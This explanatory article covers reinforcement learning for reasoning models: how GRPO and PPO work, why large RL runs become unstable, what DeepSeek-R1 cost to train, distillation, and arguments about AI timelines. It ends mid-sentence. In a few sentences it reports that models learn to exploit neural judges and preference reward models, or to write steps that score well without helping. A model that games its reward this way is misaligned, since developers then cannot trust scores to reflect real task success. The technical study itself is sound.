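# Reasoning models and reinforcement learning as a new axis of AI scaling

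## What reasoning models are and why they matter for timelines

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. The first well-known one was o1. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

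Until then, developers had improved their models mostly by scaling up the first stage of training, with bigger models, more text and more compute (the amount of calculation the chips perform). With reasoning models, they could also put more compute into a later stage of training and into the thinking that a finished model does each time someone asks it a question. Forecasts of when AI will match or pass human experts are called "timelines", and people with short timelines rely heavily on this development.

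### From predicting text to working out answers

One small sum will do to show all the pieces: what is 17 × 24? The answer is 408.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make that token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. Its training text included plenty of multiplication, but it has learned only to continue documents. Given "What is 17 × 24?", it may well continue with "What is 18 × 25?", because pages that contain one such question are often worksheets. If it does give a number, it may give 398 as easily as the correct answer, 408.

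The next step after pretraining is often supervised fine-tuning, in which people collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. With enough pairs like "What is 17 × 24?" and "408", the model learns to answer questions instead of following them with more questions. This only works where good answers are available, and the model gets no feedback on whether its own attempts are right.

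Reinforcement learning (RL) provides a training signal by scoring the model's own attempts at a problem, called rollouts. Training then makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely. For early chatbots, the scores came from human raters, who judged which replies were most useful. For a problem like 17 × 24, a few lines of code can do the scoring instead, comparing the final number with 408 and giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the answer key is the verifier. If three of the model's eight attempts end in 408, training adjusts its parameters to make those three more likely, then moves on to another problem.

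If all eight attempts had failed, there would have been nothing to reinforce. Benjamin Todd makes this point in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He writes that the method did not seem to work before 2023 because models made so many mistakes at each step that they rarely got near an answer worth rewarding.

The attempts that succeed tend to include written working, called the chain of thought, such as "24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408". Writing it out helps because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can replace one hard prediction with several easy ones. The verifier in this example checks only the final answer, 408, but training reinforces the whole successful attempt. Any style of working that tends to end in right answers therefore becomes more common,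 as does the occasional piece of bad working that reached a right answer by luck.

A model uses more inference-time compute when it produces longer working, such as checking its answer to 17 × 24 by adding "17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408". A user can also use more by asking the model the same question 64 times and taking the most common answer. The extra compute is wasted on 17 × 24, but on a problem that would take a good student an hour, it can determine whether the model solves it at all. A developer pays for RL once per model, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

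### What it means to rise with the logarithm of compute

On many tests, a model's score rises roughly with the logarithm of the compute behind it. If S is the score and C the compute, then

S(C) = a + b · log₁₀ C

where a and b are constants for a given method and test. Multiply the compute by ten and the score rises by b points, whatever the compute was to begin with.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the pattern with invented round figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A model that costs $1 million solves 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 points, so b is 20. The first extra 20 points cost $9 million and the next 20 cost $90 million. If the pattern held, the 20 after that would cost $900 million. Doubling the budget adds about six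 points, whatever the starting budget.

People disagree about how impressive this is. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord warns that a logarithmic horizontal axis makes returns look better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means that costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant. The line must also flatten eventually, because no model can score above 100%, and the part that looks straight is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

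Amodei draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic. He writes that another tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill, which is worth a great deal of money. Methods also keep improving, by his guess about fourfold a year, which lowers the price of any given score. Neither man is wrong about the shape of the curve, but both leave open how long anyone can keep multiplying the budget.

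### The o1 announcement and its two charts

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, a post that is still the usual starting point for discussions of reasoning models. Two scatter plots near the top show o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy is measured as pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. The left plot shows accuracy against the compute spent on RL, and the right plot shows it against the compute spent while the model answers. In both plots, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

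The plots became famous partly because they appeared in 2024, when many people suspected that ever-larger pretraining runs were starting to disappoint. OpenAI reported steady returns from two other sources, and its new model, o1, solved 74% of that year's AIME problems in single attempts, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling the new approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, but did not explain what they were. It also reported that RL had taught o1 to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck.

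The plots are weak evidence about the future, though. OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes and still has not disclosed the absolute amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether the RL run cost thousands of dollars or millions. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord worked out that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase, which a later version of the plots with relative figures confirmed. He reads the RL line as only half as steep as the other.

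The plots also cover only one exam, whose answers a program can mark. The straight line isn't very distinctive either. As Ord noted in the Forethought essay, researchers who ran language models hundreds or thousands of times on each problem and kept the best result got lines of much the same shape. He guessed that o1 was doing better than this brute force, but could not show it from what OpenAI had published.

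The announcement also points to a limit. OpenAI asked human raters to compare anonymous replies from o1-preview and GPT-4o to open-ended requests. The raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks.

### The argument for short timelines

The case that grew out of these results has four premises, though its proponents rarely number them:

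1. Returns are steady: each multiplication of RL compute or inference-time compute keeps buying a similar gain.
2. Spending on RL began so low that developers could multiply it very quickly.
3. The gains reach work that matters.
4. Much room remains before money, chips or training problems run short.

Amodei gave an early and influential statement of most of this in a January 2025 essay. He wrote it mainly to defend American export controls on chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. He explained that RL was a second stage on top of ordinary pretraining, and that every company was still spending little on it. Raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million, he wrote, was enough for "huge gains", and companies were hurrying to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. He called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful new method was early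 on its scaling curve and could improve fast.

He used the same idea to explain why DeepSeek had caught up with o1 so soon. The second stage was still cheap enough for any company with a strong pretrained model to afford, though he expected that to change as everyone scaled it up. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was more guarded about how widely the gains would apply, mentioning only "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" and reasoning that resembles them.

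The low starting point supports the argument less as RL spending grows. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold steps, which under a logarithmic law produce three equal gains, however fast a company takes them. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the whole training budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2025 that this point could be about a year away, and that growth would then drop from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. By October 2026, Todd was describing RL as a majority of all training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024. The low base therefore no longer adds much support, and the argument depends more on the other three premises.

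Amodei restated his position in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that nobody had published scaling laws for RL like those for pretraining. Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing performance rise with the logarithm of training time in RL, as it does in pretraining, and that this held for a wide variety of tasks, not just mathematics contests. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the wider range of tasks, because the evidence is Anthropic's own.

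He argued by analogy with early language models that the gains would extend to many tasks. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow body of fiction, did not generalise well to other text. Generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sweep of the internet. He expects RL to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will arrive within ten years. Apart from wars and other disruptions, the doubt he expressed was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

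Todd's version is broader and more hedged. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He counts RL and longer thinking as two of four drivers of progress, alongside pretraining and the software that lets models act as agents, and he expects all four to keep working until at least 2028. Around 2030, shortages of chips, electricity and researchers would start to limit progress, which would then slow unless AI had become good enough to help sustain it.

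Todd also offers a version of the argument that needs only a weaker form of the third premise. RL works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, which have much in common with AI research. If models became very good at AI research, they might speed up work on their own remaining weaknesses, so the gains would not have to extend directly to law or management. He gives transformative AI a roughly 40% chance of arriving within the next few years, barring a major pause, and says his estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

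The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments initiated at the AI Safety Summit, is more cautious about the same trends. It says they are consistent with continued improvement to 2030, but that it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau.

Each premise is disputed. Some researchers suspect that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do, given enough attempts. Patel, loosely paraphrasing the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, objects that a system able to learn as humans do would not need specially built practice tasks to master a spreadsheet. Todd himself thinks the strongest counter-argument is that most knowledge jobs include a lot of long, ill-defined work whose results can't be checked quickly, so RL has little to train on. Epoch AI suggests that developers may struggle to find or write enough hard and varied problems. Ord argues that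 the cheap part of RL scaling is nearly over. The main way to turn more compute into better answers would then be longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every question.

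## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

The 17 × 24 example did not specify how strongly each attempt should change the model. Most published recipes for reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant, to determine this. GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used batches of 48 mathematics problems from a pool of about 53,000. The model made 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each problem, for a total of 768 per step. Each rollout could contain up to 12,288 tokens of thinking and another 2,048 for the solution, so a step could generate at most about 11 million tokens. If the thinking ran too long, the software inserted a sentence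 saying that time was up, and the model had to answer based on its reasoning so far.

The verifier then gives each rollout a reward, r. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If six of the eight had been correct, each correct attempt would have +0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73, because the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight. Some variants skip the division by the standard deviation, but Khatri and colleagues found that this made little difference.

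The training software now adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity:

J = average of min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

The average covers every token of every rollout. For each token, ρ is the probability the model gives it now divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the rollout. At the start ρ is 1, and J increases when tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely.

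The clip function limits this change by holding ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. If a token in a correct rollout started with a probability of 30%, ρ reaches 1.2 once training has raised that probability to 36%, and raising it further no longer increases J. For a token in a failed rollout that also started at 30%, lowering the probability stops increasing J at 24%. The min makes the limit one-sided, so if an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, moving it back still increases J.

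In the last term, KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a reference copy, such as the model before RL. β sets how much that drift counts. Khatri and colleagues leave this term out, in line with other large runs. After the update, the chips that generate text load the new parameters and start on the next batch. The longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study took 7,400 steps.

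### Problems must be neither too easy nor too hard

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem is therefore useful only if the model solves it on some attempts but not all.

For a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Sixteen is a realistic group size: DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, according to Noam Brown of OpenAI in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides. The chance that a group is useful changes quickly with difficulty:

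| Model's success rate on the problem | Share of groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 81.5% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 14.9% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 1,000 rollouts to get one success, which is the basis for Todd's point about error-prone early models.

Problems also stop being useful for training as the model learns to solve them consistently. Khatri and colleagues ignore groups whose rewards are all the same, and they permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. DAPO, a popular 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps drawing new problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. Neither approach recovers the compute used to generate the discarded rollouts.

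### Where the method came from

An early version of the idea is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. They had a language model write out its reasoning on a set of questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in correct answers, and repeated the cycle. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it, so that hard questions could still contribute training data.

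*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO and compared it with simpler, STaR-like methods on a small model. Fine-tuning on correct answers worked better when the answers came from the current model than when they all came from the initial model. The difference appeared late in training, after the current model had diverged from the initial one. GRPO did better still. The paper attributes this to GRPO varying the weight it gives each answer, whereas the simpler methods reinforce every correct answer equally and ignore incorrect ones.

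At that stage they scored rollouts with a reward model, a second network trained to judge answers. Later in 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained their Tülu 3 models using a program to check answers, and named the approach RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 then made the combination of GRPO and checkable answers famous.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model spends 3,000 tokens on a false start, abandons it and then solves the problem, the false start gets the same advantage of +1.73 as the step that solved it. This error tends to average out because false starts are more common in failed attempts, but only over many rollouts. Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps deserve the reward.

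RL can reward each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* did this with a process reward model, a network that scores each step. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after it. This version of GRPO outperformed the version that scored only the outcome. However, it requires training the process reward model, and the reasoning model may learn to write steps that score well without helping to solve the problem.

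Alibaba's Qwen team tried to get finer credit without any judge. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, start from the observation that training makes some tokens more likely and others less. Their method looks at the stretch of text after each token and adds up how much the model's probabilities for that text have changed since it wrote the rollout:

F(t) = sum over tokens k ≥ t of γ^(k − t) · [ log p_new(k) − log p_old(k) ]

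The factor γ is slightly below 1 and halves a token's weight every 32 positions, so the sum mostly reflects the next few dozen tokens. The method multiplies the current token's advantage by exp(F), which it keeps between 1 and 1.2 in the main experiment. A token that leads into text the model is starting to favour therefore counts for up to 20% more.

That modest change more than doubled the length of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, which levelled off at an average of about 4,000 tokens with DAPO but passed 10,000 with FIPO. Pass@1 rose from 50% to 56% on the 2024 AIME exam and from 38% to 43% on the 2025 exam. Each exam has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to fewer than two problems per exam, although the scores are averaged over 32 attempts. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better credit assignment and how much from longer reasoning. Ma and colleagues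 tested the method only on mathematics and do not expect the gains to carry over to coding.

### GRPO, PPO and the value of a critic

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the same clipped objective but gets its advantages from a critic. The critic is a second network that reads an unfinished rollout and predicts its final reward. If it puts the chance of success at 25% before a step and 70% after it, the step can get an advantage of +0.45, whatever happens later. The critic therefore lets PPO assign credit to individual steps, but training it takes extra compute and memory, and its predictions may be wrong.

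A setting called λ (lambda) controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. When λ is 1, the advantage is the reward the rollout earned minus the critic's prediction. Lower values rely more on the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. This makes the advantages less noisy, but any consistent error in the critic carries over into the model.

After R1, most open-source developers dropped the critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was the right choice in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. The team, at the data and research company Scale AI, did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The rest used small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run, where measuring the ideal update takes little compute.

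They found that the answer depends on the batch size. A training update is an estimate, from a limited number of rollouts, of the direction that would most improve the model. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely the estimate matches the true direction by

expected match ≈ c / √(1 + ν / B)

where B is the number of rollouts in the batch, ν measures how noisy the method is, and c is the best match it can reach with unlimited rollouts. PPO tends to have less noise and GRPO a higher ceiling. On the cheetah task, ν for GRPO reached about 4,000 in the longest episodes. At that level, a batch of 128 achieves about 18% of the best possible match and a batch of 65,536 about 97%. A critic is thus most useful when rollouts are scarce.

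The language models followed the same pattern. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points in batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or led in batches of 1,024 and above. On longer tasks, in which a model typed commands into a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points in the smaller batches but had no lead at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 using about a quarter of the compute. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less compute.

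The critic gave a bigger advantage on longer tasks. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the pendulum task from 5 actions to 200, the batch size GRPO needed to overtake the most critic-reliant version of PPO grew from 4 to 65,536. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) had earlier concluded from similar control tasks that critics are essential for long episodes. The Scale AI results suggest that large enough batches can sometimes replace them. It is uncertain whether this holds for the largest models, because the language models in the study had only 3 and 4 billion parameters and the terminal results come from one training run per setting.

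### Why large runs become unstable

An RL run can improve for hundreds of steps before its rewards drop towards zero. Bad settings or a faulty verifier can cause this, but three other causes come from how developers organise large runs and from RL itself.

Some rollouts are far longer than others, and if the training chips wait for the slowest one, much of the hardware sits idle. Generation also takes most of the computing time, about 80% of it for GRPO in the terminal experiments of Wei and colleagues. Developers therefore run generation and training at the same time. The model may change several times before a rollout reaches the training software, so the rollout can be stale, meaning that it shows what worked for an older version of the model.

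In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO got steadily worse as the rollouts became staler, and it collapsed when they were 32 updates old. Small delays seem much less harmful. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system that limits the delay, reports a success rate of 58.9% for fresh rollouts and 55.6% for those one update old. But harder problems take longer to answer, so their rollouts are more likely to go stale, and the gap disappeared when equally hard problems were compared. That comparison shows that the stale answers were no worse, but not that training on them is harmless. Khatri and colleagues tested the training and got the best results when they let it run up to eight updates ahead of generation.

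*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that staleness and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, jointly determine whether a run is stable. Lowering the learning rate can rescue a run or only postpone its collapse. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) describe a feedback loop that can make training go wrong quickly. A biased update moves the model further from the version that generated the rollouts, which makes the next update more biased.

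The simplest remedy is to cap the delay between generating rollouts and training on them, and another is to change the updates. Successive updates on stale data tend to point in the same direction, and GAC removes some of that repetition. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with GAC on rollouts 16 updates old averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh rollouts.

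**Numerical mismatch.** Developers usually generate rollouts with one piece of software, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them up in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an AIME problem in which the generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

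To test whether such differences matter, the researchers built a generator whose probabilities exactly matched those of the training software, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the ordinary generator, the model improved until about step 280, then its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 29% to 7%. With the matched generator, it kept improving and reached 53%. To isolate the effect, these runs used a basic algorithm without clipping, but GRPO runs on a smaller model also broke down unless the two programs' probabilities matched.

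One common remedy is importance weighting. If the generator gave a token a probability of 40% and the training software gives it 20%, the token appeared twice as often as it should have, so its contribution is halved. Developers usually cap these weights because a few rare tokens could otherwise dominate an update. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this weighting is incomplete because it corrects for the choice of each token but not for the text before it.

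Other remedies reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including making both programs add numbers in the same order and using a number format with finer rounding. Khatri and colleagues used higher precision in the model's last layer. In one setup, this raised their projected success rate for a very long run from 52% to 61%.

A method that corrects for mismatch may not correct for staleness. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps, and it reached 46.5% accuracy under ideal conditions. When they made the generator less precise, a correction called score centering, which subtracts the average distortion at each point in the text, fully restored that accuracy. When they instead left the generator with its original parameters for all 40 steps, the model reached only 12.2% with score centering and 32% with the best method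 they tried.

RL makes successful approaches more common, so the model tries fewer alternatives. Researchers track this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it nearly always picks the same one. If entropy collapses, the rollouts in a group look much alike and tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. *R^3* (2026) notes that this often happens early in training. It also cites work showing that much of the variety comes from a small number of "forking tokens", where the reasoning could go several ways.

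The classic remedies for entropy collapse are a bonus for high entropy and the KL penalty in the GRPO objective. According to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), such methods can make training unstable or limit how much the reward improves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that a fixed bonus isn't enough to prevent collapse.

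DAPO instead loosens the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, the limit lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. A higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, so unusual ideas can become more common. Developers can also use more varied problems or concentrate the updates on the forking tokens.

Entropy does not detect every failure of this kind. In experiments with models that act as agents, *RAGEN-2* (2026) identifies a "template collapse", in which the reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends much on the question. Entropy can stay high while this happens. Mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the question, was a better warning sign and tracked success on the tasks much more closely.

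## DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of the method

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret when it announced the model. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results and released the parameters of its own reasoning model, R1, for anyone to download. The two models were close on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published soon afterwards, compared them on 11 tests, and o1 scored higher on six. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, though Epoch attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margins.

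*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's supplementary material disclosed for the first time what R1 had cost to train, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

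### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

As a first experiment, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model of its V3 system, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers suspected that imitating human solutions would hold the model back, because people usually leave the checking and the false starts out of the solutions they write up.

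DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer, without advising it how to reason. Programs set the rewards by checking mathematics against answer keys and running tests on code. They also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the longer preprint of the same work, explains that DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges here because models learn to exploit the judges' flaws in long RL runs. DeepSeek also left out mathematical proofs, which were too hard to mark automatically.

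R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, most of the improvement came on the hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there.

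Its responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one response that Guo and colleagues reprint, the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that this is an "aha moment", and starts the problem again. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

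DeepSeek presents the longer responses as something the model discovered for itself, but some of the growth in such runs may be padding. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Ring-Zero* and found that responses kept getting longer even on simple problems the model already solved on the first try. When they doubled one model's maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average response nearly doubled but its rewards barely improved. They attribute the extra length to a version of the training objective that gives longer responses more weight.

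R1-Zero's ability to reason also built on V3's pretraining. According to the preprint, the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a lot of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add any on purpose.

R1-Zero was poor as a product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, because its training had rewarded only right answers in the right format.

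### The stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages, which alternate between imitation and RL:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and used people and its V3 model to rewrite them in a conversational style. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these.
2. **RL on reasoning.** This repeated R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The extra reward slightly lowered performance, but made the text easier to read.
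3. **A second round of fine-tuning.** DeepSeek sampled many solutions from the model that came out of stage 2 and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then fine-tuned the base model again on all of them.
4. **RL on everything.** The last stage ran for 1,700 steps. It combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models that judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

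Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions about format. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's replies to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
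| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The extra training stages added only two points to R1-Zero's AIME score. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The extra stages did help with programming, raising the model's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,444 to 2,029, but their main effect was to make a strong but awkward model practical to use.

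### What the RL cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. The RL for R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000.

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's training at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI calculated from DeepSeek's earlier disclosures that pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million H800 chip-hours, which is consistent with that percentage. All of R1's training comes to about 5.5% of V3's pretraining compute.

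A much higher estimate from Epoch, 20%, had been circulating since January 2025. Epoch multiplied the number of training steps by the rollouts per step, the tokens per rollout and the calculations per token, and got about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform), compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining.

DeepSeek had not yet disclosed how many rollouts it used at each step, so Epoch assumed the same numbers as in DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 problems with 64 attempts at each, or 65,536 rollouts. Epoch warned that this was the least certain part of its estimate. DeepSeek actually used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts per step. The whole run therefore used about 5.3 million rollouts, compared with the 524 million Epoch had assumed.

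Epoch's estimate was only about five times too high, despite a hundredfold overestimate of the rollouts, because a second assumption cancelled much of the error. Epoch had assumed that chips would work about as efficiently during RL as during pretraining. With the real number of steps and rollouts, and Epoch's guess of 4,000 tokens per rollout, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. Longer rollouts would raise that figure, though probably not above 1%. RL therefore took 3.8% of the chip time to do what was probably less than 1% of the arithmetic. It used the chips less efficiently because a model has to write its rollouts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, whereas in pretraining it can process a whole passage at once.

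The better figure for money and chip time is 3.8%, and the 20% estimate is out of date. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or preliminary experiments, such as DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The $294,000 also excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

### Copying the reasoning instead of the training

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that had learned to reason without RL. It made them by fine-tuning existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

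On the 2024 AIME, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model 70.0%. Both beat o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, which scored 63.6%, and came within ten points of R1. Epoch AI considered the cost of fine-tuning on so few examples negligible. It suggested that this could explain why companies like OpenAI hide their models' reasoning from users, since anyone who collects enough of it can train a competing model.

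Distillation can improve a smaller model more than RL does. Tang and colleagues trained a 104-billion-parameter model with RL for 5,200 steps, and it scored 71.2% on the 2024 AIME. When they instead fine-tuned the same base model on solutions from a much larger RL-trained model, it scored 86.2%. The distilled model also scored 12 to 15 points higher on each of the five other contests they tried. The larger model had already found the good solutions, so the smaller one didn't have to find them by trial and error.

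### Who ran RL and who distilled

Developers trained some of the reasoning models that followed R1 with large RL runs, and others mainly on outputs from R1 or OpenAI's models. Benchmark scores alone don't show which method they used.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, which it had developed independently, on the same day as R1, so at least two companies outside OpenAI had got RL to work at about the same time. University groups and other small teams then began reproducing R1-Zero's training on much smaller models. Tang and colleagues note that almost all of this work stayed small-scale because few researchers could afford larger experiments.

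Larger companies followed within months. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, training its biggest models with RL and distilling them into the smaller ones. In June, the French company Mistral released Magistral, whose larger version learned to reason through RL without examples from anyone else's reasoning model. The Chinese company MiniMax released M1 the same month.

These companies also improved the method. MiniMax changed GRPO's clipping so that every token still counts towards an update, which helps a model learn from unlikely but useful steps. Khatri and colleagues adopted both this change and MiniMax's more precise last layer, as did Tang and colleagues. Mistral sent new parameters to the generating chips while rollouts were still in progress. Khatri and colleagues found that this approach reached about the same final performance as the usual one with much less compute.

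Two other well-known models from April 2025 relied on distillation. Before their RL stages, Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning from R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI estimated how much RL each then received:

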